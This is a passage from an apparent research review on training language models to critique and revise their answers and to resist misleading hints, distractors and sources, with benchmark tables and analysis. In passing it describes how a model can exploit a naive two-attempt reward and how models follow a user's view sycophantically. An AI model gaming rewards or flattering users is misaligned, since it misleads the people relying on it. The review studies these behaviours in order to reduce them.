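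A critic rewarded only for successful revisions can learn to make suggestions that often help without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. Critique-RL, by Zhiheng Xi and colleagues in the same year, therefore rewards correct verdicts in a first stage of training, then rewards helpful feedback in a second stage while preserving the accuracy of the verdicts. With Qwen2.5-7B, performance improved by 9.0% on the kinds of task used in training and by 5.7% on others. Performance here again means how well a model answers with the critic's help, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks is evidence that criticism generalises, but it doesn't show that the critic reasons better alone.

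Trained judges can generalise in the same limited sense. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains small models to decide whether a computer-using agent has completed its task. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the correct labels from 73.7% to 82.0% on desktop tasks. The judge also ranked first in one mobile and one web environment that weren't in its training data, ahead of GPT-5.4 given a few worked examples.

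Much of that success depends on gathering evidence. The judge can send a second model to inspect the live computer, for instance to see whether the agent changed a setting. Without these inspections, the trained judge's agreement fell to 74.1%, and a single round recovered most of the loss. The skill learned here is largely knowing what to check, which is of little help to a model that has to answer a mathematics or science question from the text alone.

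## Training models to correct their own answers

A model that judges an answer only has to classify it as right or wrong. To correct its own answer, it must also choose whether to keep it and, if not, produce a better one. This makes mistaken doubt harmful, because the model can discard a right answer.

### The arithmetic of a second try

Let a be the share of problems a model gets right at the first try. On the second try it abandons a share p of those right answers (correct-to-wrong flips) and repairs a share q of the wrong ones (wrong-to-correct flips). Its new accuracy is

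$$a' = a(1-p) + (1-a)q$$

Suppose a is 80%, p is 5% and q is 20%. Out of 100 problems, the model breaks 4 of its 80 right answers and fixes 4 of its 20 wrong ones, so it gains nothing, even though it repairs wrong answers at four times the rate at which it breaks right ones. Setting a′ equal to a gives the break-even point:

$$ap = (1-a)q \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{p}{q} = \frac{1-a}{a}$$

A second try raises accuracy only if p/q, the share of right answers the model abandons divided by the share of wrong ones it fixes, is below the ratio of wrong to right first answers. That ratio is 1 for a model that is right half the time, 1/4 at 80% accuracy and 1/19 at 95%. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix, so the same habit of second-guessing that helps a weak model can harm a strong one. If a model with 95% accuracy can fix a fifth of its errors, it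 must abandon no more than about 1% of its right answers to break even. Its remaining errors are probably also the hard ones, which lowers q.

Most papers report flips as shares of all problems. Dividing those shares by a or 1 − a gives p and q.

### Early failures and SCoRe

The first attempts at self-correction asked a model to review its answer without training it to do so. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their accuracy sometimes fell. Some earlier studies had reported better results, but *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) points out that several of them used the true answers to guide the revision. A model told which of its answers are wrong can leave the right ones alone, so a second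 try can hardly lower its accuracy.

Without that help, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of competition mathematics problems right at first and 41.4% after being told its solution might contain an error. It changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 10% of its wrong answers.

Kumar and colleagues first tried to fix this with supervised training. When they trained the model only on its successful corrections, it changed even more right answers to wrong ones (35%), which is unsurprising, since every example showed an answer being changed. Training on pairs of wrong and right answers worked better, but the second try still gained only 1.8 points, mostly from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. When they added examples of right answers left alone, no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Training on a fixed set of old answers also made the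 model better at correcting those answers but worse at correcting the new ones it wrote.

Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's current answers. Simply rewarding both attempts for being correct isn't enough, because a model can do well by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the model learns to improve its second attempt while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to the original model's. In the second, both attempts earn rewards, and there is a bonus for progress between them. Such a bonus can take the form

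$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Repairing an answer then earns α, breaking one costs α, and repeating an answer earns no bonus.

In one example, the trained model had to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It correctly reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1. On its second try, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, and got 24, which gives the right answer, 3.

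SCoRe improved the change in score from the first attempt to the second by 15.6 points in mathematics and 9.1 points on HumanEval. In mathematics, the untrained model lost 11.2 points on its second attempt and the trained model gained about 4.4, so most of the improvement came from the model no longer making its answers worse.

### First answers and revised answers

Researchers have since developed other ways to train self-correction, and some report results relevant to whether this training improves reasoning in general. If it does, a model's first answers should improve too. If only its revised answers improve, the model may just have learned to use a second try.

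Four methods allow at least part of this comparison. *Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduces Correction-Oriented Policy Optimization (CIPO), which uses reinforcement learning, as does *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). *Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2024) use supervised training.

| Method and test | First answer, untrained | First answer, trained | Revised answer, trained |
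|---|---|---|---|
| CIPO, 4B model, six mathematics benchmarks | 46.8 | 64.4 | not tested |
| ReCrit, 4B model, three science benchmarks | 39.2 | 37.9 | 51.5 |
| Double-Checker, 7B model, AIME24 | 56.7 | 57.3 | 66.5 |
| Double-Checker, 32B model, AIME24 | 72.1 | 77.7 | 79.8 |
| Critic-CoT, 70B model, MATH-500 | 50.4 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

CIPO and Critic-CoT improved first answers, ReCrit improved only revised ones, and Double-Checker's effect depended on model size. Some of these gains look less impressive when compared with the controls.

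### Practice on the model's own attempts

CIPO adds correction practice to ordinary reinforcement learning. At each training step, Qwen3-4B writes eight solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems. It is also given 128 of its own recent attempts, some right and some wrong, with a note that their correctness is unknown, and writes eight new solutions for each. The reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, or −1 if the solution is wrong and the attempt shown was right.

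Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems raised the first-answer average to 59.8, compared with 64.4 for CIPO. CIPO also generates twice as many solutions, so controls that generate equally many are fairer. Ren and colleagues emphasise a lead of 4.7 points over a control that tried twice as many problems per step. The lead was 3.3 points over another control, which tried each problem 16 times.

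When given 32 tries at each problem, the trained model also solved 87 of the 100 problems in AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23, compared with 81 for the best ordinary run and 73 for the untrained model. This is some evidence against the sharpening account, though a lead of six problems over the best ordinary run is small.

It is less clear that correction itself caused the improvement. CIPO preferentially replays attempts at problems of medium difficulty, which the model solves three to six times out of eight. Such problems are especially useful in GRPO because they produce both right and wrong attempts. Without this preference, CIPO's average fell to 61.0, no better than the control with 16 tries, which averaged 61.1. A run that gave the model extra tries at the same medium problems, without showing it an earlier attempt, would help separate the effect of correction from the effect of problem selection.

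The penalty for changing right answers to wrong ones mattered most. Without it, the average fell to 57.4, below that of ordinary training. Correction practice that doesn't protect right answers enough can evidently do harm, including to the model's first answers.

Ren and colleagues also tested the mathematics-trained model outside mathematics, using CriticBench, which asks models to judge solutions and to correct them.

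| Task and training | Commonsense | Symbolic | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting, untrained | 49.1 | 86.7 | 71.6 |
| Correcting, ordinary reinforcement learning | 48.9 | 89.8 | 72.3 |
| Correcting, CIPO | 48.7 | 92.7 | 74.5 |
| Judging, untrained | 58.2 | 83.7 | 50.7 |
| Judging, ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.6 | 90.5 | 54.8 |
| Judging, CIPO | 61.7 | 90.4 | 55.9 |

Compared with ordinary training, CIPO added two to three points to correction in symbolic and algorithmic tasks and nothing in commonsense. It hardly improved judging, where ordinary practice at solving mathematics had already produced most of the gain. These results show some domain transfer of the skill of correction. They don't show that the model's first answers improved in other subjects, because the paper doesn't report that test. (It does report better first answers in programming, but for a different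 model that trained on programming.)

### Changing answers under criticism

ReCrit deals with a more social kind of second try, in which a user comments on the model's answer. During training, the comment may challenge the answer, ask neutrally for a check or express agreement. The program chooses the tone at random, so a model can't succeed by learning that criticism means it should change its answer. The reward depends on how correctness changes:

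| First answer | Answer after the comment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

The tests were multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biomedicine and earth science. With Qwen3.5-4B, average accuracy after the comment rose from 38.15 to 51.49, while first-answer accuracy fell from 39.2 to 37.9. With the 9-billion-parameter version, first answers improved by only 1.3 points and answers after the comment by 10.2. ReCrit therefore taught the models to use a second try, but it gives almost no evidence that such practice improves first answers.

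The flip rates show what changed. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model abandoned between 3% and 5% of its right answers and repaired at most 2% of its wrong ones. After training, both rates were much higher:

| Subject | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 12% | 33% |
| Biomedicine | 29% | 24% |
| Earth science | 9% | 37% |

A model that switched at random among four multiple-choice options would correct wrong answers at only a third of the rate at which it changed right ones to wrong ones. The trained model did much better than that. It had become more willing to change its answers and also better at choosing when to change them.

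In biomedicine, the model's accuracy rose 11 points even though it changed right answers to wrong ones at a higher rate than it corrected wrong ones. Accuracy still rose because three-quarters of its first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% accuracy would lose about 18 points.

Part of ReCrit's gain comes from a second model of the same size, which acts after the first has responded to the comment. It reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final answer. Xu, Zhou and colleagues report results without this component only for the larger model. Reinforcement learning alone raised that model's accuracy after the comment from 45.4 to 53.0, and adding the component raised it to 55.6. The result without the component is in some ways more encouraging, because the model abandoned fewer right answers than before training (3.6%, down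 from 5.9%) and corrected three times as many wrong ones (15%, up from 5%). Adding the component raised both rates, to 10% and 25%.

Rewarding only the correctness of the last answer produced no improvement, with a score of 45.0. This reward does not distinguish fixing a wrong answer from keeping a right one, or abandoning a right answer from failing to fix a wrong one. The method's success on misleading comments does not show that it would also work against misleading hints or documents, which can contain specific false information.

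### Supervised training in revision

Supervised training can also teach revision, despite the failures that led to SCoRe. Double-Checker starts with models that have already learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of reasoning. Such models often reconsider a step while solving a problem, but that doesn't make them good at critiquing a finished answer. Xu, Chen and colleagues asked the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions to critique their own solutions to AIME24 problems, and rated 0% and 8.5% of the critiques as informative, respectively.

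They then trained both models on 1,730 examples. Some were ordinary solutions, and others were critiques, followed by corrected solutions where necessary. Stronger models wrote the examples and were told whether each answer was right when they critiqued it. At test time, each trained model critiques a summary of its last solution and tries again until it judges the answer correct or reaches a limit of three rounds for the smaller model and one for the larger.

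On AIME24, the smaller model's first answers scored about the same as those of a control trained on ordinary solutions to the same problems (57.3 against 57.1), so nearly all of its improvement came from revision. Three rounds of revision also increased its output per problem from 13,500 to 24,900 tokens, so extra reasoning time may explain part of the gain. The larger model's first answers scored 3.1 points higher than the control's, and revision added another 2.1.

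The smaller model's GPQA score rose from 20.7 to 44.4 after mostly mathematical training, but this is probably not strong evidence of transfer to science. Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 25, so the starting score probably reflects unusable answers. The final score is also no higher than the 47.1 that Wang, Song and colleagues measured for a similar model before critique training. The larger model beat its control by 2.2 points, or about four questions.

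Critic-CoT provides better evidence that first answers can improve. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct to check solutions step by step and continue from the first faulty step. GPT-4-Turbo supplied the early critiques, and the model later practised on its own solutions. First-answer accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 7.2 points, and revision added only 0.2. Training the same model on GPT-4-Turbo's correct solutions instead lowered the score from 50.4 to 48.0, so imitating those solutions doesn't explain the gain.

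The version trained on competition mathematics also improved in other subjects:

| Test | Untrained | Trained, first answer | Trained, revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (standardised exams) | 56.6 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step factual questions) | 76.2 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 76.2 | 84.1 | 84.8 |

The programming gain is about 13 tasks out of 164, more than Critique-Guided Distillation gained on the same benchmark. But the paper gives no scores on these three tests for the model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's solutions, so the cause could be mathematics training in general. A version trained on easier school mathematics gained only 1.2 points on first answers in programming and lost 1.9 on the exams. So the difficulty or content of the problems mattered, along with the practice in criticism.

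Two other versions of Critic-CoT scored lower after revising their answers. One was trained only to rewrite faulty solutions, not to recognise them. Its first answers were better than the untrained model's, but revision cut its MATH-500 score from 55.4 to 49.8. The other, trained only on the first batch of critiques, flagged 93.7% of wrong solutions, but more than a third of the solutions it flagged were correct, and revision cut its score from 53.2 to 41.2. Adding practice on the model's own solutions removed this loss, which is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' finding that mistakes made by other models, or by earlier versions of the same model, are a poor substitute for the model's current ones.

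### The self-correction blind spot

Some models can correct an error in a user's message but don't correct the same error in their own writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same mistake in both positions. In the simplest case, the question was 1 + 1 and the answer given was 3. The model corrected this answer when it appeared in the user's message, but when it appeared as the beginning of the model's own reply, the model stopped there without correcting it.

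The size of this blind spot is

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A model that corrects errors equally well in the user's message and in its own reply scores 0, and one that never corrects errors in its own reply scores 1. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the average was 64.5%. On school mathematics problems with faulty solutions, the models reached the right answer 88% of the time when the solution came from the user and 18% when it seemed to be their own. The blind spot also appeared in logic and object-tracking tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 had it too, with a score of 41.4%.

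Tsui attributes it mainly to training data. People who write example answers usually remove their mistakes first, so models rarely see an error followed by a correction. In five common datasets for supervised training, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. In two datasets of reasoning models' outputs, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

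A training experiment supports this explanation. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections shrank its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, yet the model's accuracy on the school math problems rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own reply. This is good evidence that a habit of correction can transfer between subjects. However, the 76% reduction somewhat overstates the improvement, because part of it came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors (from 65.2% to 55.6% on the same problems).

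To study the mechanism, Tsui compared the models' internal activity just after an error in their own reply with their activity just after the same error in a user's text, and found a consistent difference. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for a user's text made Llama correct more of its own errors, raising its accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to about 26%. Adding the word "Wait" after an error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, but apparently in a different way, since it hardly moved the activity in that direction. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation in which errors grow over successive steps. Awkwardly, their theory implies that almost any word should trigger a correction wherever it predicts a blind spot, because the strength the word needs is zero or negative.

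The headline figure overstates how often models miss errors they could fix. The errors were inserted, and a model may easily correct a mistake it would never have made. When Tsui gave models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had written them, they fixed only 4.3% to 10.8%. For the rest, the models may not have known the right answer. All the test items also contain errors, so the benchmark measures q but not p. A word that makes a model reconsider wrong answers could also make it abandon right ones.

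Reasoning models have little or no blind spot for their own errors, and some do slightly better with errors in their own replies than with errors from other sources. They learn to correct themselves from many examples of correction or from reinforcement learning that rewards reaching the right answer after a false start. They do much of this correction before they finish their first answer, so there is less left to correct in a separate second try.

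### Which tasks benefit from a second look

Newer models are often better at correcting their own answers than early results suggested, even without special training. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on logic, reasoning, expert knowledge and word games. For the models combined, a second try improved results on every benchmark, but the gain varied greatly with the task.

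The clearest gains came on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, where the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding such an assignment is hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula. The table compares this task with multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

| Model and task | First-try accuracy | p | q | Break-even p/q | Actual p/q | Change in points |
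|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 0.32 | 0 | +17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 1.86 | 1.93 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, BBEH | 42.0% | 23% | 27% | 1.38 | 0.87 | +5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25% | 0.19 | 0.14 | +1.1 |

The same Claude model never abandoned a right answer on the SAT problems but abandoned more than a third of its right answers on BBEH. Gemini 3 Pro Preview abandoned only 3.5% but gained little from a second try, because it had few errors left to fix and a much stricter break-even point. If it had abandoned 5%, the second try would have made it slightly worse.

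Stav and colleagues asked two other models to rate how easy each BBEH task's answers are to check and how much reasoning they need. Gains were larger on tasks rated as easier to check (a correlation of 0.65) or as needing more reasoning (0.54). On tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending films, a second try did little or made results worse. This is what we would expect from the generation-verification gap. But the second try uses more computation, and the study doesn't compare it with using the same amount to generate several independent answers.

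Whether a question comes with answer options also affects how models correct themselves. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six mostly small models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options, and let them revise up to five times. With options, the models kept most of their right answers but seldom fixed wrong ones. They changed their answers more often when there were no options, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Most of the useful changes came in the first one or two rounds, and in later rounds the models increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones.

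On tasks with no single right answer, a model may revise its answer simply because it is prompted to. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should point to several target words and avoid others. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

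## Training models to scrutinise documents, hints and sources

So far, this report has covered training models to doubt proposed answers. Models also read search results, lecture notes, answer keys and users' remarks alongside a question, and some of that material is false or irrelevant. A model that ignored all of it would be safe from bad hints but would get no help from good ones, so the goal is to teach models to judge which material to trust.

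### Irrelevant sentences

An early study, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that adding a single irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems dramatically reduced models' accuracy. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. The models tested are long out of date, but researchers still use the study's test set, GSM-IC.

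In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to resist distraction, which Shi and colleagues did not try. They used artificial word problems built from a network of linked quantities, only some of which lead to the answer. The researchers can add as many useless quantities as they like. On five-step problems, the share of GPT-4.1's solutions with every step correct fell from 26% with one useless quantity to 2% with fifteen.

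Models fine-tuned on heavily distracting problems coped better with distraction, even on problems with more steps than any in their training data. However, models trained only on problems of two to seven steps did badly on longer ones. The tests used the same artificial kind of problem as the training, so they do not show whether the skill extends to other subjects.

### One question in four contexts

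Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, tested misleading as well as irrelevant information. Their 1,000-question benchmark, MIST, takes 800 questions from existing tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge and adds 200 new ones. Each question appears in four versions that differ only in the added context.

In one of the new questions, the model has to work out the fuel cost of driving to a town 200 km away and back. The car uses 6 litres per 100 km, and fuel costs $2 a litre. The round trip is 400 km, which takes 24 litres and costs $48.

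| Condition | Added context | Untrained Qwen3-4B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 48 |
| Misleading | The official key gives 24 | 24 |
| Correct | The official key gives 48 | 48 |
| Irrelevant | The solutions in the back of the book leave this entry blank | 48 |

The false key shows the harm of trusting a key too much, a mistake a person might well make. The model could solve the problem, since it did so in the other three conditions, but it abandoned its answer when the key gave a different one.

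The benchmark's main measure is how often this happens. Let a be 1 if the model answers question i correctly in a given condition and 0 if it doesn't. The signal-induced flip rate is

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[a_i^{\text{clean}}=1 \text{ and } a_i^{\text{misleading}}=0]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[a_i^{\text{clean}}=1]}$$

Qwen3-4B answered 945 questions correctly without context but got 331 of them wrong when given a misleading hint, a flip rate of 35.0%. This rate resembles p from the section on self-correction, with a misleading hint in place of a second try. GPT-5.5 had a flip rate of 10.5%, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

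MIST tests a narrower skill than judging sources. The true and false keys match in style and apparent authority, so the model can tell them apart only by solving the problem. It then has to prefer its own working to an official answer. This is right when the working is sound, but when the model can't solve the question, following the key is usually sensible. Llama-3.2-3B scored 69.5% without context and 78.5% with correct context, so it clearly benefits from some hints.

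### Training on balanced pairs

Sun and colleagues' training method, SCOPE, uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. For a prompt z, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^+\mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^+\mid z)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^-\mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^-\mid z)}\right)$$

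Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the original model, β is a constant set to 0.1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the original to produce r⁺ rather than r⁻.

SCOPE's new element is its choice of pairs. The researchers wrote 5,000 training questions in the same four conditions, with no overlap with MIST, and looked for questions on which a misleading hint led the model to a wrong answer. That wrong response became r⁻, and the preferred response r⁺ was normally the model's own correct solution from the clean condition. This produced 1,393 usable questions for Qwen3-4B and 2,360 for Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers then used each pair with all four prompts, in equal numbers. For a question like the fuel problem, the model would learn to prefer the working that ends in 48 whether the key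 gives 24, gives 48, is uninformative or is absent.

The researchers compared SCOPE against a warning in the prompt that context may be unreliable, SFT on the preferred responses, and DPO on the misleading prompts alone.

| Model and method | Clean | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| Warning only | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 18.3 |
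| SFT | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 17.4 |
| DPO, misleading only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
| Warning only | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| SFT | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| DPO, misleading only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 23.3 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 20.6 |

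SCOPE roughly halves the flip rate on Qwen but lowers it by only about a third on Llama, although the paper says it roughly halves the rate on both models.

After training on misleading cases alone, Llama scored 56.4% with correct context, 14.5 points below its 70.9% with no context. A model that ignored the context would have scored about the same in both conditions, so Llama had apparently learned to go against the hint. This fits its training data, in which the hinted answer was always wrong. The result is a clear case of over-skepticism, yet the training would have looked successful on a test using only clean and misleading prompts. The same training didn't have this effect on Qwen, which still scored higher with correct context than with none.

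Adding the correct-context pairs removes the reward for contradicting every hint but not for ignoring hints, because a model that ignored the context could still prefer the right response in all four conditions. The trained models still benefited from correct context, though slightly less than before. It raised Qwen's score by 3.6 points and Llama's by 9.0 before training, and by 3.1 and 8.0 after SCOPE.

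Llama's rise from 78.5% to 80.0% with correct context is small enough to be noise. SCOPE's main achievement is to increase resistance without the damage that the narrower training caused. The warning was also surprisingly effective. Without any training, it reduced Qwen's flip rate to 18.3% and Llama's to 21.6%, though it lowered scores with correct context by 1.3 to 1.6 points. Much of the resistance was therefore already available in the untrained models.

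The trained models remain easy to mislead, especially when the hint looks official. After training, Qwen's flip rate fell from 60.9% to 30.4% for false answer keys and from 52.0% to 24.7% for false statements in retrieved documents. In one remaining failure, Qwen was asked to split a $100 restaurant bill among five people after adding 7% tax and a 20% tip. It could solve this with no context, but got it wrong when given a plausible search snippet.

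### Better reasoning or less disruption?

If learning to resist bad hints improved reasoning in general, accuracy should rise on questions with no added context. With SCOPE, accuracy on these questions went from 94.5% ± 0.7 to 95.0% ± 0.8 for Qwen and from 69.5% ± 1.5 to 72.0% ± 1.4 for Llama, gains of 5 and 25 questions out of 1,000. If the two measurements were independent, Qwen's gain would be about 0.5 standard errors and Llama's about 1.2. Each model was trained only once, so the error bars cover the choice of questions but not the variation between training runs. Sun and colleagues say that these uncertainties aren't meant to support claims of significance.

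Even a solid gain would be hard to interpret as transfer, because a quarter of SCOPE's training pairs use ordinary questions with no added context. For Llama, 887 of the 2,360 preferred responses came from a fallback procedure, which gave the model a private diagnostic note when its own clean answer was missing, malformed or wrong. Some of the training may therefore have taught Llama to solve problems it had previously failed.

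Leaving out the clean pairs is a better test of transfer. When the researchers did this with Qwen, its clean accuracy was 93.4%, slightly below the untrained model's. Training only on misleading cases lowered it to 91.7%. On Llama, the misleading-only version gained 1.4 points, within the error bars. Practice at resisting hints doesn't seem to have improved ordinary reasoning by itself, and on Qwen it may have slightly harmed it.

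Sun and colleagues also tested the trained models, without further training, on 300 items from each of three other datasets. The first was GSM-IC. The second, GSM-Plus, alters school mathematics problems in various ways, such as inserting sentences that fit the topic but aren't needed for the solution (*Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, 2025). The third tests sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view instead of giving the correct answer.

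| Model and training | GSM-IC accuracy | GSM-Plus accuracy | Sycophancy items, accuracy | Sycophancy items, follows user's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 98.3 | 84.0 | 57.0 | 18.0 |
| DPO, misleading only | 99.0 | 85.3 | 57.3 | 16.0 |
| SCOPE | 99.7 | 87.3 | 60.3 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 80.7 | 64.0 | 53.0 | 14.3 |
| DPO, misleading only | 90.0 | 63.3 | 51.0 | 13.0 |
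| SCOPE | 90.7 | 66.0 | 53.3 | 14.0 |

The only clear improvement is Llama's gain of 10 points, or 30 questions, on GSM-IC. Training on misleading cases alone gained 28 questions, so the benefit hardly depends on balanced training data. This is a kind of transfer, because the version trained only on misleading cases had never trained on irrelevant context, and a false answer key is quite different from a stray sentence in a word problem.

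The other gains in accuracy are between 1 and 10 questions. GSM-Plus is the most interesting of these because some of its alterations have nothing to do with distraction, but SCOPE gained only 10 questions there with Qwen and 6 with Llama. On the sycophancy items, the rate at which the models followed the user's view hardly changed. This is disappointing, because within MIST the training halved Qwen's flip rate for false beliefs stated by a user, from 14.3% to 6.8%. (The next section covers training aimed specifically at sycophancy.)

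Less disruption from misleading or irrelevant text explains these results better than improved reasoning does. About 17.7 points of Qwen's 18.2-point gain with misleading context come from keeping answers it could already produce. Less disruption is also the natural explanation for Llama's improvement on GSM-IC, but confirming this would require testing Llama on the same problems without the irrelevant sentences. If it improved equally on those, less disruption would not explain the gain.

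### Rewarding the use of good evidence

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, used harder reasoning tests. They took 11 benchmarks and added random documents, unrelated chat histories or "hard" distractors, which resemble the question but don't help to answer it. Their training data mixed plain questions with questions that came with a distractor, a useful hint or both. They trained some models with SFT, others with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and a third group with an additional reward for identifying the helpful information while reasoning.

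The table gives results for Qwen3-4B with hard distractors. BBEH-Mini is a shorter version of BBEH. The last column is the harmonic mean of all 11 scores, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores.

| Training | BBEH-Mini | AIME25 | GPQA-Diamond | All 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 14.4 | 20.8 | 24.6 |
| SFT | 11.1 | 9.3 | 14.5 | 16.7 |
| Reward for correct answers | 18.1 | 27.2 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
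| Additional reward for evidence | 22.3 | 25.5 | 36.8 | 33.4 |

Most of the overall gain came from the ordinary reward for correct answers. The reward for finding evidence added only 1.9 points on average, although it added 7.3 on GPQA-Diamond and 4.2 on BBEH-Mini.

With random documents, the paper reports a much larger effect, from 35.7 without training to 55.5 with both rewards. The 55.5 appears to be a mistake, because the 11 scores in that row have a harmonic mean of about 44.7, which makes the gain 9 points instead of nearly 20. Training with the ordinary reward alone reached 38.1.

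Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered the average score in five of six comparisons across two models and three kinds of distractor. In the sixth, it raised the average of a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs from 6.3 to 14.7 with hard distractors, but changing the prompt alone raised it to 14.4.

These results are encouraging for reasoning with messy input, but they don't show whether the models reason better or are just less disrupted by distractors, because all the scores come from prompts that contain them. On AIME25, for example, reinforcement learning nearly doubled the score, but it might have done the same on the original problems without distractors, as ordinary training on correct answers often does.

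### Labels and reputations

Nothing in a MIST prompt marks a false answer key as less reliable than a true one. In practice, a document often has a date, a publisher or a record of past errors, which a careful reader uses to judge its reliability.

In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models to use credibility labels that someone else had already assigned to documents. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and puts them in the model's prompt. Each document was labelled as having high, medium or low credibility. Existing models made little use of the labels, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 write explanations that used the documents and their labels to justify the known correct answer, then fine-tuned smaller models on those explanations.

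In training, a document's label reflected only its relevance to the question. In the tests, a news article could also get a low label because it was out of date or fabricated. The control was a Llama model trained on similar questions but without labels or explanations. All the models in the table saw the labels at test time.

| Model | Outdated news | Fabricated news |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, untrained | 48.6 | 21.3 |
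| Llama-2-7B, control | 58.9 | 38.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on labels | 82.6 | 44.2 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 67.9 | 31.5 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on labels | 83.5 | 61.3 |

The training clearly helped with outdated news. In the fabricated-news test, three-quarters of the articles were false and each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 17.0 points of Llama's 22.9-point gain on this test. Mistral gained more, but Pan and colleagues don't report how much ordinary fine-tuning alone improved its score.

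The models learned to follow a label even when the reason for it was new, which is useful transfer, but they didn't learn to detect fabricated news. The researchers had used language models to write the false articles, so they knew which ones were false and labelled them accordingly. A deployed system would need another way to assign labels, and labelling mistakes would matter a great deal. On three sets of factual questions, replacing the automatic relevance labels with perfect ones raised the trained 7-billion-parameter Llama's average by 14.4 points.

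A model might instead learn a source's reputation from experience. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two sources, each named by a random string. Each source made statements about what aliases meant, for example that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. The training data also contained questions about the aliases, with answers that agreed with everything the first source said and contradicted everything the second said.

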